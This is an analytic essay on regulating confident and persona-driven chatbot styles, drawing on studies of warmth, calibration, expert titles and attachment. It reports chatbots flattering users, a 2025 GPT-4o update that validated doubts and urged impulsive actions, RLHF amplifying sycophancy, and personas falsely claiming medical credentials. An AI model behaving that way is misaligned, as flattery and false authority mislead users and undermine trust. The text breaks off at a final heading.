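# Should regulators restrict authoritative or persona-driven chatbot styles to protect vulnerable users?

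## The question and the argument for restriction

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. Developers can adjust how confident, warm, expert and human the replies sound. Several American states now regulate this style as well as the information chatbots give, mostly with the stated aim of protecting vulnerable users. These are people whom a given style is more likely than usual to harm because of their age, an illness or their current circumstances.

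Suppose someone with a sore back asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. The chatbot might answer plainly: "Most healthy adults can take both at the doses on the packet. Anyone with kidney disease or a past stomach ulcer should ask a pharmacist first." It might answer in a very certain tone: "Absolutely. Most healthy adults can definitely take both at the doses on the packet. Anyone with kidney disease or a past stomach ulcer should, without question, ask a pharmacist first." Or it might answer as a warm character called Dr Rosa: "Dr Rosa here. I'm so sorry about your back, and I'm glad you came to me. Most healthy adults can take both at the doses on the packet. If you have kidney disease or a past stomach ulcer, please ask a pharmacist first. I'd worry about you otherwise."

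Each answer gives the same advice about the two drugs, including the exception. The answers differ in style, which means how a chatbot says something (its certainty, warmth, role and self-description), as distinct from the information it gives. The certain answer adds confidence markers, which are words or phrases that signal certainty or doubt, such as "definitely" or "I think". Dr Rosa is a persona, a consistent character that the chatbot presents, with claimed feelings and a false claim to a profession. Style in this sense can include false statements about the speaker, but these don't give the user any wrong information about ibuprofen.

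Since 19 December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down and pick a base style such as Professional, Candid or Quirky, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. According to an OpenAI help page, the choice of personality affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. Yet OpenAI's own samples differ in content as well as tone. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a request for job-interview tips gets a warm answer about strong stories and curiosity, and a cooler answer that adds researching the company and confirming the logistics. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the default personality answers "maybe" and the Candid one "not really".

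Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how a chatbot's style affects the accuracy of its answers. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content, and trained five language models on the result. On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 8.6 on medical questions, and by 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness. Three models trained on cold, curt rewrites instead did about as well as before, or better. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

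Warmth may matter more to regulators than it appears to, because it can make a chatbot less accurate. But some of the harm then comes from wrong information, and a rule about accuracy could address that part without restricting tone.

### Where the style comes from

Most of a chatbot's manner comes from training. After a language model has learned from general text, the developer has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the scoring criteria, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company says users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. This can lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts or their interests warrant.

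*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make a chatbot more sycophantic. Developers usually collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to build a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, rather than having people score every answer. If raters lean towards answers that accept the user's premise, this second model can learn to score agreement highly. If sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers the chatbot gave before this training, further training makes it more sycophantic.

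Raters favour agreeable answers less strongly than is usually suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human ratings. In the one with the widest gap, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the one with the narrowest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference depended on who did the rating. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while annotators in a five-country project slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The claim that chatbots flatter because people rate flattery highly is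 therefore too simple, though these findings don't refute the amplification argument, which needs only a tilt towards agreement among the top-scoring answers.

Providers can also change a chatbot's manner without retraining it by writing a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed before every conversation. The chatbot follows them from the next message on. Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the system prompts of three models and also found a loss of accuracy, though it was smaller and less consistent than the loss from training.

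Users supply the rest through the settings above, the characters they choose or write, and what the chatbot remembers about them. What it remembers can affect its answers even when nobody asks for a different tone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

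### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, by the company's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched the early signals over the weekend, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday 28 April began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the withdrawn model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

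The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) published the hidden instructions from before and after the fix. The old text included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new text began "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user." Willison blamed the old wording for the sycophancy. OpenAI later attributed most of the problem to training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. The training explanation seems better, because OpenAI changed the instructions first and still withdrew the model afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported a similar view among experts, who saw no easy fix short of substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

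OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add one and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

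In two days, and without announcing it, one company changed how a product with half a billion weekly users talks, then reversed the change almost as quickly. The episode is good evidence that a change in style can reach many people, but weak evidence that it harms them, because OpenAI did not say how many people the update hurt. It also doesn't isolate the effect of style, because a chatbot that endorses a false belief has changed the information it gives as well as its tone.

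### Authority and persona

Proposals to restrict chatbot style tend to conflate authority with persona. Authority involves certainty and claimed expertise, while persona, as a target for regulators, involves warmth, claimed feelings and the offer of a relationship. Dr Rosa has both, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

In other cases, an authoritative style and a persona occur separately. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer to a tax question without hedging, and that has no name and expresses no feelings, is authoritative but has hardly any persona. A companion chatbot, which can sustain a personal relationship over many conversations, can become a user's closest confidant even if it is vague about every fact.

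The feared harms also differ. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of human-like chatbots. When users credit a chatbot with expertise, the concerns raised in these studies are false beliefs and overreliance, meaning that people act on a wrong answer they could have checked. When users credit it with care or a social role, the concerns are emotional dependency, delay in seeking help, and disclosure of private details that people would otherwise have kept to themselves. Only six of the 22 studies report empirical work, so the review is better evidence of what researchers fear than of how these chatbots affect users.

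A remedy for an authoritative style can fail to address a persona-driven one, and vice versa. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between how certain a chatbot sounds and how often it is right, would not stop a character from professing love. Removing warmth can still leave a chatbot sounding authoritative. In one of OpenAI's sample questions, a user worries about a text message that someone has read but not answered. The Efficient personality replies, with neither warmth nor doubt, "You are assuming intent from silence."

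### The argument in five premises

An early version of the case for restriction came from Claypool (2023), in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen. Claypool argued that human-like design can mislead even users who know that they are talking to a machine, and that businesses choose such design because it wins trust and attention. Put into premises, the general argument is:

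1. Style changes what users believe and do, apart from content.
2. Some of these changes are harms.
3. The harms fall on people whom a regulator can identify and who cannot easily protect themselves.
4. A rule can name the style, and someone can check whether a chatbot complies.
5. The rule does more good than its costs, and more than the alternatives would.

If all five hold for the same style and the same people, regulators should restrict that style. Evidence that teenagers grow attached to companion characters does not support a rule about how confidently a chatbot answers adults' tax questions.

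One objection to Premise 1 is that tone is mere decoration, because people weigh what a chatbot tells them and know what they are dealing with. It is largely true that they know. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports, from interviews by the research institute Data & Society, that users understood they were talking to a machine and still found comfort and relief in it, so knowing this does not remove the effect. To isolate the effect of style, however, a researcher has to hold the information fixed, as in the ibuprofen example. The GPT-4o update does not isolate it, because the information changed too.

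A chatbot can influence people without harming them, and premise 2 has to account for that. A reassuring voice might get a frightened person to see a doctor. Ferrario and colleagues found that some authors defend human-like design on the grounds that it brings relief, makes people more open to care and widens access to it. They concluded that the literature supports no verdict for or against such design as a whole. At the other extreme, lawsuits over deaths allege the most serious harms, which the plaintiffs have to prove. Anyone defending restriction therefore needs to say which effects on users count as harms, and why a user's satisfaction does not settle whether they were harmed.

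Premise 3 concerns whether a regulator should interfere if adults like a flattering chatbot. The usual answer is that the people at risk are not well placed to choose, and Claypool names the young, the old and those with mental illness. Oduro's account suggests that this list is too short. Users told the institute's researchers that they turn to general-purpose chatbots when alone and upset, and Oduro holds that chatbots can mimic intimacy or escalate distress for users of any age. If vulnerability is often temporary, age checks will not detect it, which strengthens the case for a rule that covers everyone over one that protects a named group. The part of the premise about self-protection is stronger. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and so did not announce it, and users can hardly guard against a change they have not heard of. They now have a warmth setting, but those who most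 enjoy the flattery are presumably the least likely to turn it down.

Premise 4 is the reply to the charge of vagueness. A New York State Senate bill, for instance, would bar outputs to minors that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", but whether praise for a poem is flattery depends on how good the poem is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an automated grader first judge whether the user's claim is valid, then place the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. This is encouraging, but the human labels came from three of the study's own authors. And because user profiles affect replies, a chatbot could pass a test on bare questions and do worse with a user whose profile it has stored. Other styles are much easier to define and check, such as a chatbot claiming to be a doctor.

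Restriction also has drawbacks. The Business Council of New York State objected that the state's bill defined chatbots too broadly and would effectively ban minors from "increasingly essential" tools, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Others object on free speech grounds or think companies will fix such problems themselves. Premise 5 has to outweigh all of these objections together. The GPT-4o affair gives some support to each side on whether companies will fix the problems themselves. OpenAI reversed the update within days without a regulator forcing it to. But it had launched the update because users approved of it, despite its own testers' doubts, which suggests that users' approval in a short trial is a poor safeguard against sycophancy.

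### The possible instruments

"Restriction" can mean several things, some of them much milder than a ban:

- Disclosure: the chatbot has to tell users that it is not human, as California and New York require of companion chatbots.
- Default settings: the provider ships a plain manner, and users who want a warmer one switch it on.
- Bans for some users: certain styles are off limits with minors, as under the New York law that Levy (2026) describes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, in force from 1 January 2027.
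- Bans for all: no chatbot may simulate a human presence, say, whatever the user's age.
- Testing before release: the developer checks the chatbot's manner before launch, and an outside auditor may check the developer.
- Liability afterwards: the provider answers in court for harm, as eight states demanded when they sued OpenAI in October 2026.

These measures rely on the premises to different degrees. Disclosure is the easiest to check, because the required sentence is either there or not, but Oduro doubts that it achieves much when most users already know what is being disclosed. A ban for minors requires age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor. Default settings are less open to the objection to premise 3 because they let adults choose, but they leave the keenest users no better protected. With liability, lawmakers don't have to define a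 forbidden style in advance, but the harm has to happen first, and the injured person may then have to show that the chatbot's manner, not the information it gave, caused the harm.

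## How confident and authoritative speech affects users' judgement

An authoritative style satisfies premise 1 if people believe an answer more readily, or check it less, than they would if the same information were worded differently. The effect could come from emphatic words such as "definitely", plain statements with no sign of doubt, or claimed expertise such as the title "Dr". Each would call for a different rule, so regulators need to know which of them misleads people.

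### Calibration and the value of a hedge

Calibration is the match between how certain a chatbot sounds and how often it is right. It is easiest to test when the chatbot states its confidence as a number. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Words are less precise, because people disagree about how much doubt a hedge such as "I think" signals. Even so, answers that sound certain should be right more often than hedged ones.

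Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong. If every answer sounds certain, users can't pick out the errors by their wording. If the chatbot instead hedges on 200 answers, 100 of which are wrong, only 50 errors still sound certain. But 100 correct answers now sound doubtful, and some users will waste time checking them or reject them.

| When the chatbot hedges | Certain-sounding answers | Wrong among these | Hedged answers | Wrong among these |
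|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 0 | none |
| On 200 answers, chosen well | 800 | 50 (6%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| On 200 answers, chosen at random | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Always | 0 | none | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

Someone with time to check 200 answers would find 100 errors by checking the hedged ones if the chatbot chose its hedges well, but only about 30 if it hedged at random or never. Hedging on every answer is no better than never hedging, because right and wrong answers sound the same. This is true even if the chatbot is perfectly calibrated. If it began every answer with "I'm about 85% sure" and was right 85% of the time, users still wouldn't know which 150 of 1,000 answers were wrong.

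Researchers often use a number called the AUROC to measure how well doubt separates errors from correct answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In the second row of the table, the chatbot hedges on 100 of its 150 errors and 100 of its 850 correct answers, so its AUROC is (1 + 100/150 − 100/850) / 2, or about 0.77.

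### How current chatbots sound when they are wrong

Real chatbots seem to do much worse than that. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight (freely downloadable) models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question twice, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then sorted the answers by how certain they sounded. The team had not asked the models to state their confidence, so the study tested the models' ordinary wording.

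The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so hedging was a sign of error, but a weak one (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). If the chatbot with 150 errors in 1,000 answers hedged on its errors at the same rate, about 113 of them would reach users without a hedge.

The deliberately vague questions don't explain this result, because the models hedged on only 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete questions. The researchers' instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may partly explain it, since a model that has to be brief might leave out caveats.

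Most of these errors were worded as neutrally as an encyclopaedia entry. Of the wrong answers, 73.2% were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "generally", and only 2.1% contained emphatic wording such as "definitely".

In most tests of stronger models, the model states its confidence as a number. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had models from six laboratories rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models rated 120 of 167 wrong answers above 80 and only 15 below 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated almost everything between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale.

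*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best calibrated. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the most answers right, but the confidence of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed its accuracy more closely. The stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, had almost no relation to its accuracy. Developers can evidently achieve good calibration, at least when a model is asked to give its confidence as a number.

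A model can report its uncertainty when asked and still leave it out of its normal replies. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find and place it. When asked to spread their confidence over the candidate pieces, three OpenAI models spread it more widely as the instructions became vaguer. Yet in dialogue they asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

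### How people respond to certain wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, removed the answers from an AI's replies to isolate how wording affects people's reliance on it. They recruited English speakers who also spoke French, German or Japanese, 45 for each of the three languages. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in English, with only the opening words of the AI's reply to each. For example, the reply to "What is the capital of Malawi?" might stop after "It is most likely". Participants chose either to use the AI's response or to look the answer up later.

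On average, participants relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time, more often than on weak or moderate ones. To estimate how often strong wording accompanies errors, Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to add confidence markers to its answers to a large multiple-choice exam. About 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong across five languages, and 11% in English. Multiplying English speakers' reliance (66%) by the English error rate gives a risk of about 7.5% that a user relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

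That multiplication is valid only if people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, which the experiment couldn't test because it included no answers. The 15% is also less worrying than it seems, because GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording than when it used weaker wording. Readers therefore had a slight reason to trust its strongly worded answers more. For two of Meta's Llama models, strong wording didn't indicate greater accuracy, and 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers were wrong.

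Rathi and colleagues report that people rely even more on plain openings such as "The answer is" than on emphatic ones such as "I'm certain". Perhaps "I'm certain" reminds readers that doubt was possible. Chatbots also tend to give plain answers. Even with ten examples to copy, GPT-4o added a marker of certainty or doubt to only 29% of its English answers.

The results in Japanese complicate any plan to fix this with more hedging. Most of the markers GPT-4o produced in Japanese were weak, in line with normal Japanese usage. But the same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They seem to have discounted the hedges, presumably because hedging is common in Japanese. The estimated risk for Japanese was 11.7%, higher than for English. A rule that required a fixed amount of hedging would protect speakers of some languages less than others.

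The models in this study date from 2024, so its error rates are out of date. The reliance figures are less dated because they describe how people react to phrases, and people have probably changed less than the models have. However, those figures come from a quiz with nothing at stake for the participants.

In a later experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), each of 800 people saw an image with a moral scenario and an AI's complete answer, made up of a verdict and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers planted an error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail) in most of the explanations. They separately varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") through neutral ("likely", "suggests") to confident ("definitely", "without doubt"), then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

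Confident wording made readers less critical. Of those who read confidently worded explanations, 40.5% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. These rates seem to include explanations without a planted error, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect of tone remained when the researchers controlled for the type of error.

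Park and colleagues found that agreement with the verdict and trust in the system were about the same in all three conditions. This may be because the questions were moral ones, on which people already have opinions without an AI's explanation. A reader who misses an error in an answer about drug doses has less to rely on. The study didn't test such questions or observe any decision with consequences.

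### When hedges help and when they backfire

Hedges make people more cautious. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure". According to Poelitz and colleagues, the hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them less likely to accept what they read. Whether that caution helps depends on which answers are hedged, as in the table above.

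Poelitz and colleagues tested this directly with 210 people, who watched recorded moves from the puzzle task and decided whether to accept them. One of the five groups could see the AI's board, and the other four judged by its messages. Participants who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and were no better than chance at telling wrong moves from right ones. For another group, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and a hedge on exactly the moves they knew were wrong. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but 74% of the right ones.

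In deployment, nobody can place a chatbot's hedges by checking its answers against the right ones, so Poelitz and colleagues also tested hedges placed where the model reported high uncertainty. That signal had an AUROC of only about 0.55, and the benefit disappeared. Participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. The spontaneous hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted were hardly better at picking out errors, with an AUROC of 0.56. The tasks differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to expect much from simply telling today's models to hedge more.

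Displays of uncertainty can also increase reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that varied how finely an interface marked uncertainty. Marks on single words or word fragments led people to agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect errors. Marks on the relations within an answer led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. People may have taken the marks as a sign that somebody had already checked the answer. These were visual displays, so the result may not carry over to phrases like "I think".

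### Two studies that found little effect

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever, and differed in accuracy, tone and whether they included a disclaimer. Accuracy mattered most, with inaccurate advice scoring about two points lower for trust on a seven-point scale. Tone had little influence.

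Participants in this study barely noticed the change in tone, so its finding that tone didn't matter is only weak evidence against premise 1 as it applies to authoritative styles. They rated the "tentative" answers as sounding about as confident as the "confident" ones (roughly 5.0 and 4.9 out of 7 on average). All five inaccurate answers scored lower for apparent confidence than any of the ten accurate ones, whatever their wording. People seem to have judged how confident the chatbot sounded partly by whether they believed it.

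Emphatic wording may even make an error easier to spot. One inaccurate answer told the user to ignore heartburn because it "is never dangerous", and only 11.3% of participants thought this accurate. Another suggested that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 35.7% thought that accurate. The milder answer may have sounded more like a sensible doctor. But the two answers concern different complaints, so the gap may have had nothing to do with wording.

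Throughout the study, Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, no clinician checked which advice was accurate, and participants reported what they would do in an imaginary situation. The study is fair evidence that people can spot a good deal of bad medical advice, but weak evidence either way on whether tone affects their judgement.

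Its results on disclaimers have similar limits. Among the seven answers with a disclaimer, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% for a rash to 88.7% for the dismissive answer about heartburn. This wide range suggests that the complaint and the advice mattered more than the disclaimer. The disclaimers also varied, from a remark that the advice does not replace a professional opinion to a direct request to consult a professional. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that disclaimers are not a dependable safeguard, which seems right, though a well-written one might still work.

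Regulators also cannot count on accuracy to win people's trust. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations that reached the same diagnosis. One chatbot then followed clinical guidelines, and the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe, such as antibiotics for a cold. A majority preferred the second. In a second round with 100 new people, the researchers added a sentence explaining the guideline-based advice, for instance that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, and preferences shifted towards it. People trust what fits their expectations, so errors that fit them depend least on a confident tone to be believed.

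The other study that found little effect is *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), in which 360 people each talked for three minutes with one of eight agents raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each agent combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. Donations did not differ significantly between the eight agents, or between authoritative and submissive ones.

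Here too the authority was hard to notice. The researchers had told the authoritative agents to avoid questions and expressions of doubt, and to speak as "we" instead of "I". But when 193 other people judged whether an agent was authoritative or submissive, only 59.1% got it right, and for agents that were both optimistic and submissive the figure was about 24%. An analysis of the agents' text found no significant difference in expressions of certainty, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of confident wording. A donation also has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a style leads people into error.

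### Expert titles

The chatbot in the opening example called itself Dr Rosa. Experiments so far give little support to the intuitive idea that a title like this makes advice more convincing.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The difference between the two AI sources was not significant, so calling the AI a nurse did not measurably raise its credibility. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. Sound but counterintuitive advice scored 3.12, compared with 3.46 for intuitive advice, and the gap was wider when the patient had chest pain.

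One group did respond to the label. People who think they understand their health better than most doctors do, and who prefer home remedies, tended to rate the AI nurse, but not ChatGPT, as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and came from an exploratory analysis. But Landrum and colleagues point to earlier research that links such scepticism to delaying or avoiding visits to the doctor. If the finding holds up, a medical persona would appeal most to the people least likely to get a second opinion from a clinician.

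*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) gave one chatbot the title "Dr". First, a friendly chatbot called Drew chatted with 120 people and told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a web page, Drew or an expert chatbot called Dr Kerry corrected the error. People who met Dr Kerry rated it as more expert than Drew, perhaps because of the title, but all three corrections reduced the false belief about equally well.

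With 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Dr Kerry was also a newcomer to the conversation, which may have cancelled out any advantage of the title. Most importantly for regulation, Dr Kerry told the truth, so the experiment didn't test the worry that people will believe expert personas when they are wrong.

An institutional voice can make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) compared several chatbots that gave India's community health workers a mix of correct and deberately wrong advice. When a chatbot presented itself as the health department, the workers slowed down on simple questions and became better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. A chatbot with a friendly, collegial tone had the opposite effect. It came across as a colleague who agreed with them, and they complied without thinking.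 The workers were trained and already knew many of the answers, so patients might well respond differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an authoritative style is dangerous and a friendly one is safe.

### Which way of speaking misleads most

The evidence best supports the claim that plainly worded answers mislead at least as much as emphatic ones. In the answers that Sadi and colleagues sorted, there were about 35 plain or mildly qualified errors for every emphatic one. Even if a word like "definitely" doubled the chance that someone relied on an error, the others would still mislead about 17 times as many people. Rathi and colleagues also report that emphatic wording doesn't raise reliance above that for plain wording. This conclusion is limited because it combines a study that counted how often each kind of wording occurs with one that measured how people react to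 the wording without seeing an answer. No study has yet followed users of a current chatbot from a plainly worded error to a decision.

There is less evidence that emphatic certainty misleads people. Park and colleagues show that it makes people less critical, but their neutral explanations contained words like "likely", so they don't show that "definitely" is worse than no marker. None of these experiments measured how many people follow wrong advice from a chatbot with a doctor's title. For now, bans on chatbots posing as licensed professionals need another justification, such as that the claim is false.

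Premise 1 therefore holds for authority, but in a way that makes regulation difficult. A ban on emphatic words would be easy to write, but nearly all of a chatbot's errors would sound the same as they do now. Requiring chatbots to signal doubt would address the more common problem of errors stated without hedges. However, it would help only with models that hedge mainly when they are wrong, and few developers have shown that theirs do.

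## How warmth and persona affect attachment and wellbeing

The evidence on premise 1 is better for persona than for confident speech, because researchers have changed a chatbot's manner and then followed its users for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of the same model every weekday for four weeks. Some versions behaved like a friend and others like a tool. People who talked to the friendlier ones became more attached to them, but their wellbeing did not measurably change.

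### How the researchers adjusted the persona

Kirk and colleagues varied what they call relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a social bond. A relationship-seeking model uses humour, displays emotion, claims to have lived through things, shares personal disclosures that deepen over time, and acts invested in the user. A relationship-avoiding model is formal and impersonal.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's friendliness by changing its internal workings. Describing a persona in the system prompt would have been simpler, but prompts are hard to adjust in small, even steps, and users can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which its layers transform one after another before the model chooses its next word. The researchers trained another list of numbers, v, to add at a single layer. They used nearly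 16,000 examples, each with a friendly and a cold answer to the same message, and trained v until adding it made the friendly answer more likely and subtracting it made the cold answer more likely.

In the trial they applied this to Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta:

adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × v

The multiplier λ (lambda) controlled how friendly the model was, from +1 (friendliest) to −1 (coldest). A setting of 0 left the model as Meta had released it. The other two settings were +0.5 and −0.5.

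Before the trial, 297 other people rated sample conversations. Their ratings of how sociable and personal the model seemed rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. The method also resisted interference. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, steered models moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on a prompt moved by about four points. (That test used slightly stronger settings than the trial did.)

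This comes close to isolating style, but the friendlier versions were also more sycophantic. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trial only used values between −1 and +1, so the gap between its versions was presumably smaller. Scores on most of the other tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and mathematics, changed little within that range. Participants with a warm model therefore probably got both more agreement and more warmth, and the trial can't show which of the two made them attached to it.

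### What changed over four weeks

Each participant kept the same version throughout and talked to it for five to ten minutes a day. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about British policy. Independently of topic, half got a model that remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started stayed to the end.

The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

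| What participants reported | Friendly minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Finding the AI likeable | +5.4 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
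| Seeing the AI as more friend than tool | +14.5 |

The first row shows separation distress, the researchers' main measure of attachment. It is based on how strongly people agreed each week with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The six-point difference is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance, and the other measures of attachment moved in the same direction.

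In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people tired of the friendly versions and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendly ones. Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily growing bond. People also felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the friendly versions.

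The trial's only behavioural measure gives weaker evidence of attachment. At the end, participants could say goodbye to their AI or simply leave. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and about 44% did it. The rate varied between versions and was highest at a moderately friendly setting, but overall the friendly and cold models did not differ significantly. Most of the evidence for attachment therefore comes from participants' own reports.

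The researchers gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The difference between friendly and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make it unlikely that a month with a friendly persona helped or harmed the average participant by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. They don't rule out rare severe outcomes, or effects that take a year of long nightly conversations to develop.

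The conversation topic mattered more than the persona on some measures. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a friendly manner did. People who discussed emotional topics also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect this difference reflects a missed benefit more than a direct harm. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the policy debaters had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same, though this comparison was not randomised.

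### Moderate warmth and memory

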